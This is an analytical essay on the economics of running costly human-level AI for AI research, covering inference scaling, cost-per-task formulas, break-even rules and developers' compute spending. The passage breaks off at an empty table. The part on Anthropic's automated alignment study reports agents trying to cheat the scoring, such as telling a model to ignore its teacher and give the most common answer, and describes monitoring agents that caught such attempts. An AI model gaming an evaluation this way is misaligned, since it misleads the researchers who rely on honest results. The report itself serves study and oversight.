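# Expensive human-level AI in AI research: would it pay, and would it cut its own running cost?

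## The argument and what it assumes

Human-level AI here means an AI system that can do the whole job of a skilled AI researcher at a computer, whatever it costs to run. The first such system may be expensive. If it costs more than the people it could replace, most employers will have no reason to use it, and human-level AI could exist for a time but change little. One counter-argument is that this period would be short. The system's developer could put a few instances (running copies of the system, with all the computation they use) to work on AI research, where their work might be worth even a very high cost. Part of that research would go into making the system cheaper, and ordinary employers could soon afford it too.

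### Training, inference and tokens

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters, which developers set by training. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the model predicts each next word in trillions of words of text, and a program adjusts the parameters after each prediction. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and AI companies charge per token.

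A developer pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, gives a rough formula for the total in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Leaving out constant factors, the computation that a model uses over its lifetime is

C ≈ N × D + P + d × N × I

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, P the computation for the later stages of training, d the number of times people use the model, and I the number of tokens it produces each time. Ord puts in round figures for a model of the GPT-4 class: a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. Inference then overtakes pre-training after ten billion answers, a point that Ord believes commercial systems usually pass. A larger model costs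 more both to train and to run, since N appears in both terms. Longer answers raise only the cost of running it.

Inference scaling means getting better results by spending more computation on each task, through longer reasoning or more attempts. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the time the employee then has for the job. A client report written in ten minutes will be worse than one that took a thousand minutes, with drafts and corrections that the client never sees. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first well-known model to work this way, writing out a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Inference scaling varies in how well it substitutes for a bigger training run. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a revised version of the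 essay, reports that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

### How many copies, and at what price

Before reasoning models, people commonly expected human-level AI to be cheap to run once someone had paid to train it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, estimated how many copies could run, starting from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a forecast of the computation that such a system would need. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one running copy would use 10¹⁴ per second. At that rate, the training computation equals 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run several hundred million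 copies for a year, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. A more modest version of this expectation persists. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, writes that the resources used for training could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Doubts about running cost go back at least to 2021. OpenAI then charged 6 cents for 750 words from GPT-3, its largest model. If a model a thousand times larger cost a thousand times as much to run, the same 750 words would cost $60, about what a good human writer might charge. One weakness of this calculation is that it starts from OpenAI's price rather than its hardware cost, which a rough estimate at the time put some 250 times lower. A year later, *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) argued that models already needed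 dozens of specialised chips just to store their parameters, so running many copies would take a great many chips. Both objections extrapolated from model size, and neither gave a reason to think that running a model would become more expensive relative to training it.

The reason came from inference scaling. Ord argued in February 2025 that if a developer reaches a given level of ability by spending 100 times more inference on each task, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies as they could of an equally able model that got there through pre-training. The copies may instead be slower, as Ord notes in the later version, but the amount of work done per day falls by the same factor. Taken alone, this reduction would still leave enough copies for a large research staff at any AI company. One per cent of Karnofsky's 300 million copies is 3 million, and 1% of a million is 10,000.

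The effect on price matters more. Each further tenfold increase in inference can raise the cost of a task by up to ten times. In the interview, Ord gives the example of a system that was on course to cost $1 an hour but instead costs $10,000 an hour, because its developer got the last 10,000-fold of scaling from inference. Companies would rush to hand jobs over to the system at $1 an hour, but at $10,000 it might at first affect very little. Ord sees an advantage in that, because researchers could study the system for safety and governments could watch it at work before it transformed the economy. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord expects growing inference to strain both developers' ability to serve a model and customers' ability to pay for it.

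Ord expects the price to fall. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord describes it dropping from $10,000 an hour to $5,000 and then $2,000, with new groups of users coming in at each step. Ord also raises the possibility that a company would keep an extremely expensive system for important work of its own. The counter-argument starts from that possibility, with the further claim that the important work might include bringing the price down.

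### A worked example and four premises

Suppose that a human-level system produces one researcher's yearly output for $10 million, while a human AI researcher costs $1 million a year and an ordinary office worker $100,000. These are round numbers for illustration, not forecasts. The affordability gap is the cost of a piece of work done by the AI divided by the cost of the same work done by a person. The gap is 10 for the AI researcher and 100 for the office worker, provided that a year of office work takes the system as much computation as a year of research. Office work might take less, since a developer can set the amount of inference for each task, and the second gap would then be smaller. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, $10 million comes to $5,000 an hour, the second step on Ord's falling scale of prices.

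The gap compares the cost, now and later, of work of the same quality. This needs care because the newest system is usually better than the last and often more expensive. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman expects the AI services that cost him $200 a month to cost $20 a month a year later, but he also expects to be spending more by then on whatever has replaced them. The gap for the original system would have shrunk by a factor of ten even though his bills had gone up.

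The counter-argument needs four things to be true.

| Premise | In the worked example | Steps that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system costs more than ordinary labour | The gap against an office worker is well above 1 | Working out what one AI researcher costs to run |
| 2. A few instances still pay in AI research | A researcher-year of output is worth more than $10 million to the developer | Calculating when instances pay for themselves; judging whether a developer would keep the system for research |
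| 3. Part of their work lowers the cost of inference | The $10 million falls because of what the instances find | Separating hardware limits from software limits; checking savings that AI has already made; checking tests of AI as an efficiency researcher |
| 4. The reductions are large and fast enough to close the gap | The cost falls to $1 million, then to $100,000, before the savings run out | Estimating how fast savings would enlarge the AI workforce; checking what could slow or use up the savings |

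If the first premise is false, the conclusion needs no argument, because a system cheaper than ordinary labour would spread at once. The evidence for the premise is mixed. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), used a chart from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long a human would need for them. Dividing a task's cost by that human time gives an hourly rate. At their most economical task lengths, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, against about $120 for a human software engineer. Near the limit of their abilities they cost far more. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks that would take a human an hour and a half, and it failed half of them. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising. However, the chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from the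 price of o1, which was older and more expensive.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research interprets the trend differently. AI systems now take on bigger jobs, which cost more whether a human or an AI does them. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), Greenblatt argues that AI gets closer to being uneconomic only when its cost rises as a fraction of the human cost, and suspects that most progress during 2025 involved no such rise. This is a good reason to define the gap as a ratio. It also means that the expensive first system is a possibility to reason from, since current trends don't clearly predict it.

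The second premise requires that researchers of that quality be scarce, and that one more year of their output be worth over $10 million to the developer. Otherwise the developer would not pay $10 million for what a $1 million employee would do equally well. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that AI researchers run on the same chips that a company needs for serving customers, training its next model and testing ideas. The magazine's very rough guess is that these uses take 60%, 30% and 10% of the total. It concludes that if a shortage of computation for experiments limits research, a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas merely equal those of the best humans, because they would waste chips. This objection is strongest against plans to turn a whole training cluster over to millions of AI researchers. A handful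 of instances would displace far fewer experiments, but each would still have to produce more than an extra $10 million of experiments could.

AI research can be profitable without lowering the running cost of the AI that does it. A developer might instead use its instances to build a more capable successor. The third premise is that at least some of the effort goes into efficiency, for example into training a cheaper model to reproduce the costly one's output. This is a weaker claim than the better-known hypothesis examined in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that AI able to automate the whole of AI research would build better AI, which would build better AI again, in a runaway loop. The counter-argument about cost requires only that the same abilities become available at a hundredth of the price. It can succeed even if each round of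 savings is harder to find than the last, as long as enough rounds come before the savings stop.

For the fourth premise, there is at least a trend to start from. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that cost $50,000 when AI could first do it would cost $500 two years later. For example, Epoch AI found that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The December model was newer and had a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold at an annual rate.

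If the trend applied to the worked example, the gap of 10 would close in 12 to 17 months and the gap of 100 in two to three years. Human researchers and better chips, with whatever help current AI gives, have produced that trend, so an expensive human-level system would deserve credit for closing the gap only if it sped the trend up or kept it going for longer. The trend may also overstate the true savings. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on benchmarks but are more brittle elsewhere, and that below some size a model is probably too small for general work however it is trained. Ord expects costs to reach a floor eventually. Nobody knows how low that floor is, and it could still be too expensive for almost every job.

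## Working out what one AI researcher costs to run

The $10 million in the worked example is an assumption. For a real system, a developer or customer can build up the figure from the cost of individual tasks:

expected cost per finished task = (attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token + checking hours × wage) ÷ chance of success

The part in brackets is the cost of one round of work, in which the system makes one or more attempts and a person checks the results. The chance of success is the chance that a round produces an acceptable result. If it is 50%, a task needs two rounds on average. Dividing by the chance of success already accounts for repeated rounds, so "attempts" should count only those in a single round.

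*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposed the same measure without the human time. It divides the cost of an attempt by the probability that the attempt gives a correct answer, so the cost is infinite if the model can never do the task. Tokens per attempt include both those the model reads and those it writes, and the price per token is an average over both. An AI researcher also needs experiment compute, the computation used to test ideas. Human researchers need it too, so a fair comparison either includes it for both or leaves it out for both.

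Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI. Suppose a research task would take a human researcher a 40-hour week. At $1 million a year for 2,000 hours, the researcher costs $500 an hour and the task $20,000. The AI makes four attempts at once, each reading 100 million tokens and writing 20 million. Each attempt costs $1,000 for input and $1,000 for output, so the four cost $8,000. A colleague spends six hours checking the results, which adds $3,000 and brings the round to $11,000. If half of such rounds succeed, the expected cost of a success is $11,000 ÷ 0.5, or $22,000, and the affordability gap is $22,000 ÷ $20,000, or 1.1. Counting only the $2,000 for one attempt would put the gap at 0.1.

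Cheaper inference reduces only the token part of this cost. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the round would cost $3,800, made up of $800 for tokens and the same $3,000 for checking, and the finished task would cost $7,600. The gap would fall from 1.1 to 0.38, a factor of just under three. If $1 million of the $10 million in the worked example paid for human checking, no saving on inference could bring the total below $1 million, which is still ten times the cost of an office worker. A human-level system should need less supervision than today's models, because it could check work about as well as a human colleague. Human researchers also have colleagues review their work, so only the extra checking should count towards the gap.

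### Failed attempts and human checking

A common error is to average the cost of only the successful runs. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a theorem-proving system finds a proof for $1 in 80% of attempts, finds one for $100 in another 10%, and fails after spending $100 in the last 10%. The successful attempts cost $12 on average. With failures included, the average attempt costs $20.80, and since nine in ten attempts succeed, each proof costs about $23.

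Extra attempts can make the work cheaper. Suppose two copies of the same system run side by side and both stop as soon as one has a proof. In 96% of cases at least one copy finds the quick proof, for $2 in total. With failures included, the cost per proof falls from $23 to about $10, because a quick success in one copy ends an expensive search in the other. Erol and colleagues tested two other ways of spending more tokens, majority voting (a model answers several times and the most common answer wins) and self-refinement (a model revises its own answer). The small gains in accuracy rarely justified the cost.

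These calculations assume that attempts are independent. A 50% success rate across many tasks could mean that the model has an even chance of solving each task on any attempt, in which case repeated attempts will usually work. It could also mean that the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. A company would then need human researchers for the unsolved half, however many attempts the model made.

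The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of finished work. Erol and colleagues calculated the expected cost of a correct answer when a company can use either a model or a human expert, whichever is cheaper for the problem. For problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the expected cost was $15.33 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $2.85 with OpenAI's o1. Tokens from o1 cost far more, but the small model failed so often that the human had to do most of the work.

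People also often leave out supervision, and its cost depends on how easily a result can be tested. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its Claude Mythos Preview model found, each for roughly $100,000 at public prices. One weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the researchers could confirm it by running it. The other attack, on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES, is far too slow to run. Claude developed it in about a week, writing a billion tokens. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic estimates that people spent several hundred hours learning the field, checking the result and writing the paper. At $500 an hour, 300 hours would cost $150,000, more than the tokens did. The researchers were not experts in cryptography, and experts might have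 taken less time.

*EULER* (2026), a test of a team of AI agents for mathematical research, includes human time in its cost per solution. It adds the cost of computation to the cost of expert time, at $200 an hour, and divides the total by the share of problems with a verified solution. The full system cost 1.12 times as much per solution as a simpler direct search, with a margin of error from 0.91 to 1.36. At $100 an hour the ratio was 1.03, and at $400 it was 1.21. The comparison depends on the wage, as it will whenever one method needs more human time than another. The calculation leaves out 552 hours of one-time development work, worth about $110,000 at $200 an hour. The more problems the system solves, the less this work adds to the cost of each solution.

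### Which price to put on a token

A company that buys AI work from a developer should calculate its costs from the public price, since that is what it pays. When ordinary employers can afford the system therefore depends on that price.

The serving cost is what the developer pays in chips, energy and facilities to run the model. It is the right figure for judging how cheap the system could become, because software savings reduce it directly and a developer can't charge less than it for long. Developers rarely publish it, but Anthropic's filing to go public gives an upper limit. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.08 times its spending on computation. That spending includes training new models, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026), so serving customers must have cost less than 48 cents per dollar of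 revenue. This is an average over subscriptions, discounts and many models, so the figure for any one model could be quite different.

A developer that is short of chips has to consider their opportunity cost, meaning what they would have earned in their best other use. If it turns away a paying customer to run its own instance, the instance costs it that customer's revenue. If a training run or an experiment would have been worth more, the instance costs more still. But an instance that runs on idle chips costs little more than electricity. If the $10 million in the worked example is all inference at the public price, and Anthropic's average applies, the serving cost would be under $4.8 million. A developer with spare chips would then face a gap of less than 5, compared with 10 for an outside customer.

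Average costs can also understate the cost of adding one more instance. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's ratio of revenue to spending on computation fell to 1.72. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Anthropic attributed the decline mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing capacity. A developer that has to rent chips at short notice to run more AI researchers would pay that higher rate.

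### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports inference use across the company's research organisation. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. At 250 working days a year, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year respectively, and the $10 million system would cost $40,000 a day. OpenAI counts everyone in the organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the median may understate what someone who runs experiments all day would use.

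The money pays for help for human researchers. OpenAI calls its system an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the priorities and judge the results, and planning is a minimal share of what the agents write. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once. The $600 doesn't include the time people spend on this work. A researcher paid $500 an hour who spends two hours a day directing and correcting agents adds $1,000 a day.

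OpenAI also reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and notes that the total includes agents running at the same time. Treating these as researcher-hours would be another error, because an agent may do a day's worth of programming in an hour or spend it on a useless search. In a separate report on its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI found that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of users on its staff regularly used more than 60 agent-hours a day. If agent-hours were researcher-hours, each of those people would have had the output of seven extra colleagues.

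The top tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day each and the next four tenths at least $600, so average use must be at least $940 a day, or about $38 per agent-hour. Dividing the median of $600 by the average of 24.8 agent-hours gives only $24 because median use is lower than average use.

Anthropic's alignment study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, is closer to a complete research project by AI. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000, or $22.50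 per agent-hour. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days at $500 an hour each, their time would have cost $56,000.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the $18,000 pays for tokens and for training the small models in the experiments. It doesn't pay for the people who designed the problem so that a computer could score it, and who then found and disqualified the agents' attempts to cheat. In one attempt, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to ignore its teacher and give that answer. The researchers also ran a second team of nine agents without assigned starting points, which made much less progress.

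AI can take over some of this checking. In a follow-up study by Anthropic, a monitoring agent read every method before the research agent could run it. Claude Opus 4.8 also searched about 1,600 transcripts for cheating and found attempts in 39. This adds to the token bill but takes fewer human hours.

The cost per finished task also depends on what counts as finished. The agents got a high score on the test problem for $18,000, but if the task was to find a method that improves Anthropic's own models, they may not have finished it. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. However, they tried only one method and suspect that they applied it badly.

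The HAWK attack took about 60 hours and $100,000, or $1,670 an hour. Several agents worked on it together, and a researcher who was not an expert in the field gave occasional advice, mostly about managing the project. If the researcher spent 40 hours on it at $500 an hour, the total was $120,000. Anthropic then looked for weaknesses in other ciphers and describes some of the improvements it found as fairly limited. The cost of a typical discovery would have to include those searches too.

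| Case | Cost and hours | Hourly rate | What one hour means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, median researcher | $600 over 8 hours | $75 | An hour of a person's workday, with agents helping |
| OpenAI, 90th percentile | $7,000 over 8 hours | $875 | The same |
| OpenAI, whole research organisation | At least $940 over 24.8 hours | At least $38 | An hour of one agent running |
| Anthropic's alignment agents | $18,000 over 800 hours | $22.50 | An hour of one agent running, with its experiments |
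| HAWK attack | $100,000 over 60 hours | $1,670 | An hour on the clock for a team of agents |

The HAWK attack team cost 11 times as much per clock hour as the nine alignment agents together, which cost $150 per hour over five days (120 hours). The ratio rises to 74 if the HAWK team's cost per clock hour is compared with the cost of an hour's work by one alignment agent. Anthropic doesn't give the number of agents in the HAWK team, so nobody outside the company can work out its hourly cost per agent.

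The affordability gap is instead calculated per hour of human work that the AI replaces. For HAWK, there is no good estimate of how long a human expert would have needed to find the same attack. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding it, but that doesn't tell us how many hours they spent looking for this particular weakness. With supervision included, the gap was 0.12 if a researcher who costs $1 million a year would have needed a full year, and 1.4 if a month would have been enough. The alignment study has the same problem, because no human reached a score of 0.97.

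### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

The METR chart that Ord used to work out the cost of AI per hour of human work also shows how that cost changes with task length. A person's cost is roughly proportional to task length, but the models' costs eventually rise faster. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. For xAI's Grok 4, the figure rose from 40 cents at its most economical task length to $13 near its limit.

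The cost formula gives one reason for this. Suppose, as Ord has proposed elsewhere, that an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. Its chance of finishing then falls by half every time the task grows by a fixed length. Take an agent that succeeds at half of two-hour tasks and uses $10 of tokens per hour of human work, and ignore the cost of checking:

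| Length of task for a human | Chance of success | Cost of one attempt | Cost per finished task | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 in 2 | $20 | $40 | $20 |
| 4 hours | 1 in 4 | $40 | $160 | $40 |
| 8 hours | 1 in 16 | $80 | $1,280 | $160 |
| 16 hours | 1 in 256 | $160 | $40,960 | $2,560 |

At $120 an hour, a human engineer becomes cheaper than this agent once a task takes more than about seven hours. Supervision can raise that threshold. If a person splits the eight-hour task into four parts and checks each part before the agent goes on, the agent needs two tries per part on average, or eight in all. The tokens cost $160, and eight 15-minute checks at $120 an hour cost $240. The $400 total is less than a third of the cost of restarting the whole task after every mistake. This may partly explain why OpenAI's researchers step in so often on longer tasks.

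A better model also raises the task length at which hourly costs rise steeply. If an agent used the same number of tokens but succeeded at half of eight-hour tasks, it would cost $20 per human hour on the task that cost the weaker agent $160. Hourly costs can therefore rise steeply with task length for each model and still stay flat from one generation of models to the next.

METR's records of individual runs suggest that hourly costs have stayed flat. With tokens at public prices, successful runs on tasks near each model's 50% limit cost roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that share hasn't grown as the tasks have become longer. This supports Greenblatt's view that runs cost more mostly because the tasks are bigger. It also suggests that Ord's hourly figures are too high, because his chart shows the spending limit per task that a model needs to reach a given task length, and that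 limit has to cover the longest tasks the model solves. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but on the chart it needed a limit of more than $10 to reach that range. The 3% is probably too low, since models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failed runs raises the cost noticeably for OpenAI's early reasoning models but changes little for most others. Neither calculation includes the cost of human checking.

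On this evidence, the first human-level system would be expensive mainly if its developer reached that level by running a model near the limit of its ability, with very long reasoning and many attempts. Costs rise steeply near that limit, so a somewhat better model could do the same work for much less, even at the same price per token.

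## Calculating when a few expensive instances pay for themselves

A system that costs $10 million a year to run might pay for itself in AI research, because an improvement to a developer's software applies to every chip that runs the software. If an instance finds a way to run a model with 1% less computation, the developer can copy the new code to a hundred thousand chips almost as cheaply as to one. The same system can't pay for itself by doing an office job worth $100,000 a year. Most office work can't be reused the way software can, since a set of accounts, for example, is useful only once and to one company.

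### The break-even rule

An instance that works on efficiency pays for itself if

fraction of the computing bill saved × yearly bill × years the saving lasts > cost of the instance

For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing, a 0.1% cut lasting one year saves $10 million, so the instance in the worked example breaks even. A developer that spends $10 million a year would have to eliminate its entire bill to break even. A small company could not recover the cost through savings on its own computing, but it might still profit by selling the discovery to a larger one.

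The fraction is of the whole bill, and most improvements affect only part of it. Suppose an instance rewrites a kernel, the low-level code that carries out one of a model's mathematical operations on a chip, so that the operation takes 5% less time. If the operation accounts for 10% of running time and the new code works on only 40% of the developer's chips, the saving is 5% × 10% × 40%, or 0.2% of the bill. For the developer with the $10 billion bill, that is still $20 million a year.

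How long a saving lasts depends on what the instance improved. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, count about four months between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that of GPT-5.2, which may have had a different underlying model. A trick that worked only on GPT-5 would then have lost much of its value. With an annual bill of $10 billion, it would have had to cut spending by 0.3% to save $10 million in those four months. A better way of scheduling work across chips could carry over from one model to the next. If the bill grew fourfold in the second year, a lasting saving of 0.1% would be worth $10 million in the first year and $40 million in the second.

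Failed research counts too. If only one instance in four finds anything useful in a year, that one has to save 0.4%.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend on computation

A bill of $10 billion a year is no longer large for a leading developer. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Sacra, compared with $8.945 billion in the whole first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Josh You, in an analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that the company's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

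OpenAI started from a higher level. Epoch AI reports that it has committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Its third-quarter results are consistent with that spending. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) gives revenue of about $10 billion for the quarter, which, added to the loss, means adjusted costs were almost $21 billion.

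| Developer and period | Computing bill | Saving that covers $10 million in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $433 million | 2.3% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 0.15% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 0.15% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, as a yearly rate | $39.5 billion | 0.025% |
| OpenAI, 2026 commitment | $50 billion | 0.02% |

At Anthropic, the saving needed to justify the same $10 million instance has fallen by a factor of about 90 in three years, entirely because the company now runs many more chips. The comparison between companies is less exact because Anthropic pays for the computation behind sales of its models through cloud partners, whereas OpenAI did not before 2026 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

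A saving in inference doesn't reduce the cost of training, so the total saving also depends on how a company divides its computation between research and serving customers. In 2024, most of OpenAI's computation went to research. Epoch AI worked from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. They gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled that item to $2 billion, which brings training and research to $5 billion, nearly three-quarters of the total.

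By 2025, serving customers took a larger share. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference that year, or 40% of its computation, which would make the total $22 billion. If the total was instead a third of the $50 billion budget for 2026, it was about $17 billion and inference took just over half. For Anthropic, Epoch AI gives $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference in 2025, based on press reports of the company's projections. That also puts inference at 40%.

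If OpenAI's inference share is still 40%, it will spend about $20 billion on inference in 2026. An instance that made only inference cheaper would then have to save 0.05% of that to cover its $10 million. An instance that made only research and training cheaper would have to save 0.03% of the other $30 billion.

These savings may not reduce a developer's bill, because it has already signed contracts for much of its computation. Sacra reports that Anthropic has commitments of $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. If its software becomes 1% more efficient, Anthropic still owes that money, but it can use 1% of its chips for other work. The saving is then worth whatever those chips are worth to the company.

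Freed chips are probably worth more than the average chip at present. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the cost of Anthropic's expensive short-term capacity at $5 billion for the third quarter, about half of its computing bill. For each chip it frees, a developer in that position can avoid renting another at the highest rate.

This may not last. Anthropic plans to replace the short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and most of its $895.4 billion in commitments is for computation and infrastructure. If the company ever had more chips than it could use, freeing a few more would be worth very little.

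### Getting more from experiments

An instance can also pay for itself by making better use of experiment compute. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, most research compute goes to exploration before the run that produces a finished model. A good researcher can get more out of that compute by dropping uninformative experiments, finding bugs before large runs start, or testing ideas on small models first.

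Suppose a researcher has 2,000 GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs, for a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, they cost 2,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours, or about $35 million. Replacing a human researcher who costs $1 million a year with an AI that costs $10 million would raise the total cost of the research by 25%, from $36 million to $45 million.

The developer could instead hire the human and spend the other $9 million on about 500 more GPUs, so the AI is the better choice only if it can get more out of 2,000 GPUs than the human can out of 2,500. The AI in the worked example only matches one human researcher, so it passes this test only if the developer can't hire another researcher as good.

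Few researchers probably had 2,000 GPUs each in 2025. Subtracting inference from the two estimates of OpenAI's total computing spending that year leaves $8 billion to $13 billion for research and training. Sevilla and colleagues put the company's average staff in late 2025 at 3,500. If a quarter of them ran experiments, each of those researchers had $9 million to $15 million of computation, or about 500 to 900 GPUs at $2 an hour. With experiments at that level included in both costs, the AI researcher would cost 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the human one. Research budgets have grown quickly since then, which lowers the ratio.

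The human researcher may also cost more than $1 million. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's base salary averages $310,000, plus about 40% in benefits, and report that the company awarded $6 billion in stock during 2025. If that stock is divided among 3,500 people, salary, benefits and stock total about $2.1 million each, though this average includes staff who do no research. At $2 million, the affordability gap for a researcher would be 5 instead of 10.

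Speed alone adds less than one might expect, because experiments still take time to run. If a researcher spends half the time writing code and half waiting for experiments, an AI that does the same job but writes code ten times faster would finish each project in 55% of the time, raising output by about 80%. Giving the AI more chips would shorten the wait, but would take those chips from other people's experiments. Choosing experiments well isn't limited in this way, because it gets more out of the chips the researcher already has.

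Efficiency work also has to save enough to cover its experiments. An instance that needs $35 million of experiments to find its savings has to recover $45 million in all, or 0.45% of a $10 billion bill. Some efficiency work needs much less spending on experiments. A programmer can time a new kernel on a few chips, but a new training method may need a series of large runs to show that it still works at full scale.

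### Counting only what the instance adds

A saving counts in favour of the instance only if the developer would not have made it without the instance. A human researcher using cheaper AI might find the same saving. Adding $1.75 million of inference a year, the minimum among the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by inference use, brings the cost of a $1 million researcher to $2.75 million.

Suppose this person would find a saving of 0.08% on a $10 billion bill. That saving is worth $8 million, so the developer would gain $5.25 million after costs. Suppose the $10 million instance would find a saving of 0.12%, worth $12 million, for a gain of $2 million. The instance passes the break-even rule, but the developer would gain more from the person. To match the person's $5.25 million, the instance would have to save a little over 0.15%.

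This comparison applies when the developer must choose between the person and the instance. If they would find different savings, the developer can employ both, and the instance only has to recover its own cost. The same is true if the developer has already hired every suitable researcher it can find.

Even then, if the developer's own staff would have found the saving six months later, or a rival would have published it by then, the instance deserves credit for only those six months. "Years the saving lasts" in the break-even rule should therefore end when the developer would have had the improvement anyway. This could shorten the period considerably in a field where many people work on the same problems.

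The instance also has to return more than other uses of the same money. Ten million dollars would pay for about 570 GPUs for a year. If the best use of those GPUs would return $30 million, an efficiency instance has to save 0.3% of a $10 billion bill rather than 0.1%.

Several of these adjustments can apply at once. For example, a developer might have a $40 billion annual bill, close to Anthropic's current rate. The instance and its experiments cost $45 million and have a 50% chance of finding an improvement, which the developer's staff would otherwise have found six months later. The required saving is $45 million ÷ ($40 billion × 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.45%. This is 18 times the 0.025% from the simple rule, but still small enough that a high running cost does not by itself rule out using the system for research.

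### How many instances are worth running

The calculations so far concern a single instance. A second is usually worth less, because the developer will have given the most promising problem to the first. The two may also find the same improvement, which adds nothing the second time. Instances also have to share the chips used for experiments. If a developer sets aside 100,000 GPUs, 50 instances can have 2,000 each, but 500 can have only 200 each.

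To see the effect on numbers, suppose that the first instance saves 1% of the bill, the second half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. These figures are only for illustration. With a $10 billion bill, the first instance is worth $100 million a year and the tenth $10 million. The developer should keep adding instances until the next one would save less than it costs:

| Yearly cost of one instance | Number worth running with a $10 billion bill | Their combined saving | Number worth running with a $50 billion bill |
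|---|---|---|---|
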